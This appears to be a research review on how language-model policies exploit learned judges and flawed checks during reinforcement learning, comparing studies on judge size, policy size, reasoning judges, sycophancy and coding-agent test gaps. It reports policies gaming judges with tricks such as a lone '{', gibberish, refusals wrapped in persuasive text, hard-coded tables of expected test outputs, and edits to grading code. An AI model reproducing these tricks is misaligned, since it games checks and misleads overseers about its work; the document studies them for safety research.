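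A better judge also cannot fix a poor checklist. After medical training with the strong judge, panel members applying the checklist preferred the trained policy to the original model on 86% of prompts. When asked to judge overall quality without the checklist, they preferred the original on 78%. About 90% of the checklist weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. The trained policy's answers were more comprehensive, but they were nearly three times as long and contained more mistakes. The judge mostly applied its instructions correctly, so an even larger judge would probably have rewarded the same answers.

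### Larger policies

The experiments that enlarge the policy but keep the same judge come closest to testing the pessimists' prediction about a fixed rater. Gao and colleagues did this with policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They had expected the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster, but the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL, and the proxy overestimated both by almost the same amount. The result was similar with proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters.

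One explanation they offer is that this training mostly reweights answers the starting model could already write. A bigger policy would start with a better model of how people write, but training would not push it any harder toward the proxy's weaknesses. They also warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the trends might not hold once policies can. They tested only two policy sizes, so they could easily have missed a bend in the curve.

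The larger policy improved less during training because it started from a higher score. Hou and colleagues also found smaller gains for larger policies, over a much wider range of sizes. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks shrank from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9B to 200B. They describe this as inverse scaling, but it does not by itself support the pessimists, because the study did not measure exploitation. The gains could have shrunk without it, either because the larger policies had little left to learn or because the reward model could not identify their best answers.

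Mahmoud and colleagues measured the effect of policy size in their medical setting with the weak judge, repeating the run with 14B and 32B policies. At each of the three sizes, the exploitation rate, which is the share of new credits that were false, started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies did earn higher scores from the panel. These results rule out the idea that only small policies exploit a weak judge. They are also modest evidence against the idea that a stronger policy exploits the same judge more. The evidence is only modest because there was one run at each size, and because two policies with the same exploitation rate can have quite different numbers of false credits.

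The creative writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues are the exception. In these, larger policies began to decline sooner. With a 4B judge trained to reason, the 8B policy reached its best gold rating around step 130 and the 4B policy around step 320. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies were still near their best when the recorded runs ended at about step 460.

The decline looks like exploitation of the judge, not just training that has stopped helping. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4B policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. These gold ratings imply that the gold evaluator would pick a story from step 460 over one from step 320 only about 15% of the time. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the gold rating was 577 just ten steps before the end, but the two ratings were clearly moving apart.

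Pessimists can fairly cite this result, but it has two weaknesses. First, Raychev and colleagues measured time in training steps, and their surviving KL records are too heavily processed to show how far each policy had moved. An 8B policy might move further in 130 steps than a 4B policy, which would mean the larger policy was simply under more optimization pressure. Second, they ran each setting only once, and the step at which a single run peaks can be due to chance.

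When the 4B judge instead gave a verdict without reasoning, larger policies reached higher gold ratings up to 8B, with no early decline. The policy and judge sizes were the same as before, so a difference in size was not enough to cause the problem by itself. However, several of the best runs peaked between steps 420 and 460, at the end of the recorded period, and may have declined afterward. Loosening the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point also raised gold ratings under an answer-only judge, which suggests that those runs had not yet reached the point where further optimization lowers the gold rating.

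Whether it was better to enlarge the policy or the judge depended on the kind of judge. With answer-only judges, an 8B policy and a 4B judge did better than a 4B policy and an 8B judge (1,645 against 1,513). With reasoning judges, the combination with the larger judge did better (1,488 against 1,402).

### The more accurate judge can be the worse trainer

When Raychev and colleagues tested the judges on fixed pairs of human stories, those that reasoned first were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size. But when the judges were used for training, the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher gold rating in seven of eight matched settings, by an average of about 107 Elo points. The exception was the smallest policy. Similarly, during the training of a single 4B reasoning judge, a version that was right 79% of the time trained a better policy than a later version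 that was right 82% of the time.

This is hard to reconcile with the guess that judges with equal error are equally robust. It fits the earlier example of two raters who wrongly accept the same number of answers, one at random and the other whenever an answer cites a source. A policy can learn to exploit only the second rater, by citing sources.

Liu and colleagues also found that a judge's accuracy on fixed answers was a poor guide to how well it trained a model, but reasoning judges appeared to train models far better. After fine-tuning, a 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more closely than a 4B reasoning judge (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet the policies trained by the 14B judge collapsed in the way described above, while those trained by the 4B and 8B reasoning judges kept improving by the gold judge's scores, slowly for the first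 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly.

The researchers then inspected more than 100 outputs from one of the successful policies. In every one, the policy refused an ordinary request and surrounded the refusal with text that led the judge to rate refusing as correct. The gold judge gave these answers high marks, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which compares chatbots' answers on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. This 8B policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing section, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and not far behind OpenAI's o3.

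An 8B policy trained by a 4B judge learned to fool a judge of about 120B that it had never trained against. This is striking if one expects failure to depend mainly on the capability gap, because the gap heavily favoured the larger judge. The policy's sudden improvement after hundreds of steps with little change also resembles the late jump that Steinhardt predicted. However, the policy seems to have found a working trick by chance, and there is no sign that it had weighed honest answers against dishonest ones.

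Several of the study's other comparisons are also hard to interpret, because the best gold scores may come from fooling the gold judge. Liu and colleagues varied how much the 8B judge reasoned, from an average of 43 tokens per answer to 200 and then to 982. Its agreement with the gold judge rose from 80 to 86 to 89, and the policies' gold scores improved too. The higher scores could mean that more reasoning makes a judge safer to train against, or that the policies became better at deceiving the gold judge. The results for the smaller 1.7B judges are easier to interpret. Policies trained against the 1.7B judge with reasoning declined by the gold judge's scores, but less severely than those trained against the 1.7B judge without it.

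Reasoning may have looked harmful in one study and helpful in the other partly because the judges learned to reason in different ways. Liu and colleagues first trained theirs to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When they skipped that step and used only reinforcement learning, as Raychev and colleagues had done, the 4B judge's agreement barely changed (from 85.9 to 85.1), but the policies trained with it collapsed like those trained with judges that didn't reason. This is fairly consistent with what Raychev and colleagues found.

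Alternatively, each study may have favoured the judges that most resembled its gold evaluator. Liu and colleagues used a gold judge that reasoned before scoring, and judges that had copied its reasoning did best. Raychev and colleagues used a gold evaluator that gave only a verdict, and answer-only judges did best. They raise this possibility themselves, and two of their checks also cast doubt on the answer-only judges' advantage. When both policy and judge were 4B, 94% of the stories from the answer-only run's best point began with the same opening line, which few readers would call good creative writing. When a different, much larger model compared the two kinds of policy, it chose the answer-only one in 42 of 80 cases, only slightly more than half. Most of this literature faces a similar problem, because a learned gold evaluator is itself a model, and training can produce outputs that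 it scores wrongly.

### The direction of each effect

The experiments that enlarge only the policy help estimate the fixed-rater slope, which is how much failure changes as the policy grows and the rater stays the same. Two of the three found a slope near zero over the sizes they tried. The experiments that enlarge the judge are harder to interpret, because a larger judge is better and also narrows its gap with the policy. Enlarging the judge alone cannot show which of these protects against failure. Wang varied both judge and policy to try to separate them.

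In the table, a minus sign means exploitation fell or started later as the model grew, a plus sign means it rose or started sooner, and a zero means no clear change.

| Study | What changed | Sign | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reward model, 3 million to 3B | − | Damage built up more slowly |
| Gao and colleagues | Policy, 1.2B to 6B | 0 | Peak at almost the same KL |
| Hou and colleagues | Reward model, 9B to 32B | not measured | Slightly better policies on reasoning tasks |
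| Hou and colleagues | Policy, 9B to 200B | not measured | Smaller gains from training |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | Reward model, 7B to 72B | − | Judged by answer length only |
| Raychev and colleagues | Judge, 0.6B to 14B | probably − | Higher gold ratings, less steadily with reasoning judges |
| Raychev and colleagues | Policy, 0.6B to 8B, reasoning judge | + | Decline began sooner |
| Raychev and colleagues | Policy, 0.6B to 8B, answer-only judge | 0 | No early decline at any size |
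| Mahmoud and colleagues | Weak judge to strong judge | − | Rising rate became a flat one |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Policy, 7B to 32B, weak judge | 0 | Rise of about 25 points at each size |
| Liu and colleagues | Judge without reasoning, 1.7B to 14B | − | Later, but still severe by the end |
| Liu and colleagues | Reasoning judge, 1.7B to 8B | unclear | Policies of the larger judges fooled the gold judge too |

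## Is the cause the gap or the judge's own quality?

The experiments that enlarged only the judge are consistent with two explanations. Exploitation may depend on how far the policy's ability exceeds the judge's (the gap hypothesis), or on how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, with the policy's ability making little difference (the judge hypothesis).

Human raters might stop improving while policies get much stronger. The gap hypothesis predicts that these policies would exploit the raters more than present policies do, and the judge hypothesis predicts that they would not.

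### Why most experiments cannot tell them apart

Kenton and colleagues state the gap hypothesis when they write that exploitation "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". In one experiment, they turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its responses to under fifty words, and the policy learned to exploit it faster. But these changes both made the judge worse and widened the gap, so we would expect this result whether the cause is the gap or the judge's own quality. The model of oversight by Engels and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because they built it on the assumption that the outcome depends on the difference between two skill scores.

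Changing only the policy is more informative, since the judge hypothesis predicts no effect. But a larger policy also learns at its own rate and makes different mistakes, so a change in exploitation need not come from the gap. The comparison of equal gaps described earlier is more direct, and it requires crossing several policies with several judges. Here is a small version with invented solve rates:

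| | Judge solves 50% | Judge solves 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Policy solves 40% | gap of −10 points | gap of −30 points |
| Policy solves 60% | gap of +10 points | gap of −10 points |

The gap hypothesis predicts equal exploitation in the two cells at −10 points, while the judge hypothesis predicts equal exploitation within each column.

### Wang's twelve cells

Wang ran a crossed experiment of this kind in October 2026, using grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The policies were Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems before reinforcement learning. The eight judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and stayed frozen. Each judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, but no answer key, and judged whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No".

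Only some of the judges faced both policies, so there were twelve cells, with two to four runs each. The judge's lead is the logit measure introduced earlier, and a larger lead means a smaller capability gap. Onset is the step at which the fooled fraction reached 0.3, and the plateau is the average fooled fraction late in training.

| Policy | Judge | Judge's AUC | Judge's lead | Onset (step) | Plateau |
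|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 0.740 | 1.8 | 14 | 0.98 |
| 0.5B | OLMo 1B | 0.759 | 1.9 | 13 | 0.99 |
| 0.5B | Llama 3B | 0.762 | 1.9 | 19 | 0.83 |
| 0.5B | OLMo 7B | 0.829 | 2.3 | 17 | 0.85 |
| 0.5B | Llama 8B | 0.842 | 2.4 | 23 | 0.67 |
| 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.844 | 2.4 | 17 | 0.82 |
| 0.5B | Qwen 7B | 0.885 | 2.7 | 49 | 0.37 |
| 1.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.3 | 17 | 0.97 |
| 1.5B | Llama 3B | 0.697 | 0.4 | 34 | 0.80 |
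| 1.5B | Qwen 0.6B | 0.702 | 0.4 | 18 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.808 | 1.0 | 23 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 0.873 | 1.5 | 45 | 0.41 |

Before training anything against the Qwen 3B judge, Wang picked two pairs of cells for which the gap hypothesis makes a clear prediction. One pair compares the 0.5B policy and the 3B judge (a lead of 2.40) with the 1.5B policy and the 7B judge (a lead of 1.49). If the gap determines how quickly a judge is fooled, fooling the 3B judge should take at least as long, because its lead is larger. But its policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 after about 26 steps, 3.5 times sooner than the 90 steps in the other cell, and plateaued 0.40 higher.

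The other pair showed the same pattern, but less strongly. The 0.5B policy took about 19 steps to reach 0.5 against the Qwen 1.5B judge, which had a lead of 1.76. The 1.5B policy took 37 steps against the 3B judge, which had a lead of only 0.99.

These pairs fit the gap hypothesis poorly, but they don't show that the judge alone is responsible, because the smaller policy faced the worse judge in both. Four judges faced both policies, and if the gap hypothesis were right, the larger policy should have exploited each of them more. Its plateau was about the same against three of them and lower against the Qwen 3B judge (0.65 compared with 0.82). Against the 7B judge, it reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 at about the same time as the smaller policy, but reached 0.5 in roughly half as many steps.

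Over all twelve cells, the rank correlation between the plateau and the judge's AUC was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between the plateau and the judge's lead was −0.30, and its interval included zero. The difference between the two correlations appears to favor the judge hypothesis, but its interval runs from −0.95 to 0.00. For onset, neither correlation was clearly different from zero. Wang concludes that the study cannot formally separate the hypotheses.

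More runs of the same cells would be of limited help. For any one policy, the judge's lead is the logit of its AUC minus a constant, so lead and AUC rank the judges identically. Only comparisons between policies can distinguish the two measures, and there were only two policies.

The AUC also partly reflects the policy's ability as well as the judge's quality, since all four shared judges had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers.

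AUC also doesn't capture everything that matters about a judge. The Llama 8B and Qwen 3B judges had almost the same AUC and the same lead over the 0.5B policy, but the Llama judge's plateau was 0.67 and the Qwen judge's was 0.82. Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less deeply. Size predicted the plateau poorly between families, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters had plateaus of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo).

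### What the policies learned

None of the policies became detectably better at arithmetic under a judge. The Qwen 3B judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's held-out answers before training and 91% afterwards, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. Under the OLMo 1B judge, the share of correct answers fell to 2%. In the gold-label control runs, the larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points in accuracy (interval 1.3 to 9.6), while the smaller policy's gain of 2.2 points could be chance. So only the larger policy's failure to improve is clearly due to the judges.

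Most of the answers that fooled the judges were confidently written and contained ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then wrote "5 (Randy) + 8 (Peter) + 28 (Quincy) = 31 pictures". The right total is 41. The Qwen 7B judge, the best in the study, accepted the answer with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

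Wang and an AI agent read 220 wrong answers that had fooled a judge, drawn from eleven of the cells. In 127 of them the first error was a wrong plan, such as a missing step or the wrong operation, and in 54 it was an arithmetic slip. The wrong answers that fooled a judge were usually shorter than the ones that didn't, so padding does not explain why the judges accepted them.

### The missing regime

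Pessimists worry about policies that are stronger than their raters. Eleven of Wang's twelve cells had a judge at least as large as its policy, and the exception is a weak test. Wang first tried a 0.5B judge from the policy's own family, but its AUC was 0.581, below the preset minimum of 0.60. The replacement, a newer 0.6B Qwen model, solved 58.5% of the held-out problems, about 2.5 points less than the policy's 61%.

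The policy fooled the small judge about as quickly and as thoroughly as it fooled the Qwen 1.5B judge, so there is no sign of a gap effect. However, the plateau for the 1.5B judge was already 0.97, so a wider gap could hardly have raised it. The small judge also came from a different model generation and used a different prompt format. Wang had written beforehand that this cell could not distinguish between the hypotheses.

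The study gives some evidence that, when the judge is stronger than the policy, the judge's quality matters more than the size of its lead. It barely tests the case that pessimists care about, in which the policy is far stronger than the judge. Such a policy might find kinds of judge error that a policy of similar ability to the judge never would, and the trend in these twelve cells may then no longer hold.

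### One model as both policy and judge

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) removed the difference in size by having a Qwen3 model answer GSM8K problems and then judge its own answers without an answer key. Zhou trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The model had to reply in a terse format that suppressed reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many mistakes to exploit.

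After two rounds with a 4B model, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.2. The result held in three runs on the full test set of 1,319 questions. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's approval did not become inflated.

Zhou also repeated the procedure at other sizes. The false-positive rates below come from the original model, frozen and used as the judge. The last column gives the fooled fraction calculated from these rates.

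| Size of both models | False-positive rate before | After | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 65% | 89% | 0.69 |
| 8B | 44% | 93% | 0.88 |
| 14B | 60% | 89% | 0.73 |

Here the policy and judge grow together, so the gap in parameters is always zero. The judge hypothesis predicts less exploitation as the judge improves, but there is no sign of that. The 8B judge started the strictest and ended up accepting the most wrong answers. The gap hypothesis predicts level exploitation at a constant gap, so this result favors it, contrary to Wang's. The evidence is weak, though, because each run used only 128 questions and all three rates finished close to the ceiling, where real differences between judges would be hard to see.

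Stronger judges did somewhat better at assessing answers from a policy trained against another judge. A 14B model accepted 57% of the 4B policy's wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards, while the 4B judge accepted 65% and 91%. Requiring three judges from different families to agree offered little protection once the policy was trained against all three. The share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%.

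Chance also seems to affect whether exploitation begins. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12B Gemma model, approval became inflated in three of five runs and barely changed in the other two.

### A judge that could have known better

The gap in Zhou's experiment is zero by parameter count but large by solve rate. When the 4B judge solved the problems itself, with room to reason, it got 93% right, while the policy's terse answers were right about 20% of the time. The policy still learned to fool the judge, so a judge's greater ability is evidently not enough if the judge doesn't use it.

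Telling the judge to work out the answer before scoring didn't help much, and it still accepted 72% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When Zhou required it to write down its own answer before comparing, with the policy's answer still in view, the false-positive rate fell to 1.2%. This requirement changed whether the policy's answer could influence the judge's, but it didn't change the gap or the judge's underlying ability, because the model and the problems were the same.

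This procedure makes the judge's ability count in a way that simple arithmetic can describe. If the judge accepts an answer only when it matches its own, it accepts a wrong answer only by making the same mistake independently. So

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's solve rate,

where the solve rate is measured on the problems that the policy got wrong. For a judge that solves 93% of those, the limit is 7%. For a judge that solves 30%, it is 70%, and that judge would also reject many correct answers because it couldn't reproduce them. The method therefore promises least where the policy is well ahead of its judge. Results on programming problems fit this. There Zhou simply selected the answers a judge liked best from a pool of sixteen, without any training. Committing to a solution first made an 8B judge harder to fool and a 1.7B judge slightly easier, because most of the smaller judge's own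 solutions were wrong.

Zhou used a version of this check as the training reward, hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The check prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

### More accurate judges that still fail

If the judge's own quality is the cause, developers need to know which aspect of it matters. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers was a poor guide in the experiments on creative writing and general requests, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found the same in mathematics. The researchers trained a 7B policy with two 1.5B judges, one a fine-tuned version of the other. These judges did see the answer key. A simple program compared each answer with the key, and the judge gave a second opinion on the answers the program rejected.

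Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate. In tests on difficult cases, the share of correct answers that it recognized rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 rounds of training, the policy's reward from the fine-tuned judge rose sharply while its answers got worse according to GPT-4o, the gold judge. The policy had learned to output a lone "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the fine-tuned judge accepted. The same policy trained with the original judge did not learn to do this, and its best average score across six benchmarks was higher (57.3 compared with 55.6).

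The two judges were the same size and faced the same policy, so parameter count cannot explain their different outcomes. Neither can accuracy, since the more accurate judge failed. High accuracy does not necessarily lead to failure, though. xVerify, a 3B judge, was more accurate than both, and its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Its developers had trained it to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chances to influence the judge.

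Size also didn't reliably predict how often a judge accepted bad answers. Given thirteen kinds of empty or manipulative answer, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% on average, while a version of the same size specialized for mathematics accepted 12%.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) examines which kind of judging error harms training. A 4B policy explained why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request, and a program computed exactly which facts had mattered, so the researchers could score every explanation correctly while rewarding the policy with deliberately flawed checks. Before training, they measured each check's selection error, or how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher.

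A check that scored explanations only on the decision had a selection error of 50%, no better than chance. Yet the true quality of the explanations fell only slightly, from 0.731 to 0.714, because nearly every explanation got full marks and the policy had almost nothing to learn from. Another check scored only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision. Its selection error was just 21%, but true quality fell to 0.667 while the check's own score reached 0.94. The policy had learned to cite nearly everything, for instance eight facts where three mattered.

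Arunkumar and colleagues attribute the damage to the direction of this check's errors, since it scored explanations with surplus facts too highly and the policy could easily add such facts. The harm from this check recurred in all ten of their replication comparisons, though its size varied a good deal. Most of their flawed checks were simple programs, so the result may not fully apply to AI judges.

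### Where the policy's habits meet the judge's flaws

Lyu and colleagues brought the policy back into the picture in November 2026 by trying to predict, before training, which loophole a policy would find. Their reasoning is that training can reinforce a trick only if the policy sometimes tries it and the judge sometimes rewards it. For each trick they calculated

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts.

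Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. If 2% of them use some trick and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the trick is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A second trick that appears in only 0.5% of answers, but that the judge accepts 90% of the time, is rewarded about 1.2 times. The policy should learn the more common trick first, even though the judge is worse at catching the rarer one.

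They tested this with fourteen tricks, thirteen of them from Huang and colleagues. Their 1.5B policy almost never used these tricks unprompted (19 times in 174,760 answers), so they fine-tuned it on data that contained the tricks in varying amounts. They then did 36 main training runs with seven judges. The policy exploited its judge in 12 runs, and each time the trick it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. Using the judge's false-positive rate alone identified the right trick in 6 of these runs, and using the policy's starting habits alone identified it in 2. For six further runs with only two tricks in the data, the researchers recorded their predictions beforehand, and all six were correct.

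This helps explain why the two 1.5B judges gave different results. Huang and colleagues had guessed that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge. When Lyu and colleagues trained identical starting policies against both judges on hard questions, the fine-tuned judge failed in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original on 13%, so the fine-tuned judge rewarded the same habit in the policy far more often.

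The audit also found that larger judges were not always harder to fool. A 0.5B version of xVerify, a third of the policy's size, accepted each of the fourteen tricks on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. A 35B Qwen model from 2026 accepted "{" on 85% of problems. All these judges had the answer key, so they only had to compare answers, which makes mathematical ability less relevant than it was in Wang's study.

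The policy's habits seem to matter most at the start. In four of the two-trick runs, the policy first exploited the more common trick, although the judge accepted the other one more often. In three of those four, the other trick later took over. If that pattern is general, the policy's habits would influence how soon exploitation begins, and the judge's flaws would matter more for where it ends up. Wang's results would fit, since the judge's AUC was clearly related to the plateau but not to the onset.

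On this account, the risk depends on whether a particular policy tends to produce what a particular judge wrongly accepts, so a choice between "the gap" and "the judge" is incomplete. Capability could still matter a great deal by changing what the policy produces. Researchers already knew about the fourteen tricks, and a stronger policy may find others that no audit includes.

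## Do more capable models exploit flawed rewards more?

Experiments that vary a model's capability while keeping the reward formula or test suite fixed come close to measuring the fixed-rater slope. In early experiments with hand-written rewards, more capable agents often scored worse on the true reward, but among recent language models, the stronger ones sometimes exploit flawed checks less.

### Small agents with hand-written rewards

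Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used reinforcement learning to train small agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and paired each with a true reward that they did not use in training.

They varied capability in four ways. Mostly they changed the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some settings they also trained the agent for longer, let it act more precisely, or gave it better information. As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and suddenly in four of those five. The other kinds of capability had similar effects where the team tested them. For example, finer control over the cars' acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered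 the true reward.

One of the sudden drops happened in a task where cars merge onto a highway. The true goal included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped on the ramp and stayed there.

Simple arithmetic shows why that earns a higher reward. Suppose ten cars, including one on the ramp, all drive at 20 metres per second if that car merges. If it stays put, the other nine drive at 25, so the average speed rises to 22.5 even though one car is standing still. Over three kilometres, everyone's commute takes 150 seconds if the car merges. If it stays put and takes ten minutes in all, the average commute is 168 seconds. In the real experiment, Pan and colleagues labelled 23 policies of various sizes on this task and judged 7 of them problematic.

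The smaller networks showed little sign of this change. Pan and colleagues also built automatic detectors that compared each policy with a smaller, trusted one, but every detector did poorly on at least one task (an AUC below 0.6). Steinhardt later predicted a similar jump in deception once models pass a threshold, but the larger traffic agents seem only to have found a strategy that the smaller ones missed.

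Two of the five failures are debatable. The larger COVID agents imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Their true reward fell because it included a political penalty for acting before people could see a problem. The larger insulin agents reduced the patient's medical risk, but the true reward was based on the cost of treatment. At the study's prices of $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit for about every 4,200 units. Many patients would prefer the safer treatment even if it cost more.

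In Riverraid, when the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, larger agents flew better, survived longer and earned more points, which were the true reward. So greater capability lowered the true reward only where the best way to earn the proxy reward no longer served the true goal.

These agents also started from scratch, without human writing to imitate, and had no rater to fool. This may partly explain why Gao and colleagues, who trained language models, found almost no difference between their two policy sizes.

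### Agreeing with the user

The early evidence on language models concerned sycophancy. Perez and colleagues (2022) generated test questions automatically and found that larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the same work as also finding that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. Sycophancy therefore increased with model size, but this was not exploitation of a rater, because feedback training did not produce it.

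Other early results conflicted. Wei and colleagues (2023) found that sycophancy grew with scale in Google's PaLM models and that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised it further. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran one of the opinion tests on OpenAI models and found little or no sycophancy until they were instruction-tuned.

On factual questions, recent results mostly suggest the opposite. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open-weight models with between 0.3 and 32 billion parameters. They chose questions that each model could answer, then added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. The endorsement came from the user, an expert or a majority, or included a bribe. Larger instruction-tuned models accepted the wrong answer less often. Among base models, size made little difference.

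To explain this, De Marez and colleagues split resistance into two parts. The margin is how strongly the model favours the right answer before anyone interferes:

margin = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer).

The push is how much the added sentence reduces that margin, and the model changes its answer when the push exceeds the margin. With only two options, a margin of 3 means a 95% chance of the right answer, and a push of 2 lowers that to 73%. A model with a margin of 1 starts at 73%, and the same push lowers that to 27%, so it changes its answer. Among instruction-tuned models, the larger ones had bigger margins, and the added sentence reduced those margins somewhat less.

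Instruction tuning made the model more robust in 17 of 23 matched pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. The margin may also explain part of the conflict with Perez and colleagues' results. Knowing more helps a model resist a false claim, but it helps less when the user states a political or philosophical opinion.

Other studies also generally find that larger models are less sycophantic. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that larger models abandon correct answers less often when a user disagrees. On medical questions, *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that sycophancy clearly declined with size across Qwen 3 models from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, but the decline was weaker in the Llama 3 family.

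*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports an exception. On 100 hard mathematics problems with misleading hints, GPT-5.1 was sycophantic in 8 cases and the much older GPT-3.5 in none. But GPT-3.5 was not generally better at resisting, since it was sycophantic 24 to 32% of the time on an easier set of questions. The study's explanation is that to be sycophantic on the hard problems, a model needs some ability to construct a plausible argument for the wrong number.

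More feedback training does not always increase sycophancy either. Yao and colleagues followed several families of open models through their training stages. When a user objected to a correct answer without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept the answer, but every later version they could compare with its base gave it up more often. This tendency grew at each stage in the OLMo-2 family. In the Tülu 3 family, it was worst after training on example answers, and preference training then reduced it.

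### Visible and hidden tests

Coding agents offer a closer parallel to feedback training, because they revise their work to pass a check. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents 30 large programming tasks. The reference solutions ranged from about 1,500 lines for a parser for JSON, a common data format, to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel.

The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. When it has finished, the researchers run hidden tests that combine those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test asks for all of these in one query. The specification already requires the combinations, so a correct program passes both sets. The measure is

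gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Models that scored higher on the MMLU exam questions passed more of the hidden tests, so they had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden pass rates, but no model had a gap of zero.

This is somewhat encouraging, but the measure includes honest failures as well as cheating. The most common problem was a program whose parts worked separately but not together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of its hidden ones, which Zhao and colleagues do not consider deliberate. Deliberate exploits were rare. Stronger models may therefore have smaller gaps because they are better programmers, whether or not they are less willing to cheat.

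One of the rare exploits came from OpenAI's Codex agent, which was asked to write a compiler for the C programming language. The agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a 2,900-line table of the outputs that the visible tests expected, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program that chose between the agent's attempts kept the table because it ranked them only by their scores on the visible tests.

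A gap between visible and hidden test scores can also come from the test suite used in development. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under human supervision, using a large standard test suite that contained only valid programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of its hidden tests. Most of the failures were on invalid programs that it compiled instead of rejecting.

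The worst gap rose with task size, from 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines to 100 points on tasks over 25,000. If developers give stronger models larger tasks, the gap in everyday use could stay level or grow even while it shrinks on any particular task.

More attempts did not reliably help. In an earlier version of the study, agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. Their code seemed faster in isolation more often than it sped up a full training run, and this gap grew from 26 points after 10 steps to 58 after 100.

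### Ability and inclination

A comparison of two DeepSeek models suggests that training can change how often a model cheats without changing its abilities much. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of AI evaluation and safety, cites the figures from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026). Thaman gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as searching server logs and building data pipelines, and recorded shortcuts like copying answers from the grader's files, editing the grading code or inventing an intermediate result.

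DeepSeek-V3 took such a shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1 to 2.6) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0 to 18.5). The two models share their architecture and pretraining. V3's later training relied mostly on example answers, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Their success rates were similar, at 77.8% and 81.2%. Thaman warns that reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference, because all of their later training differs.

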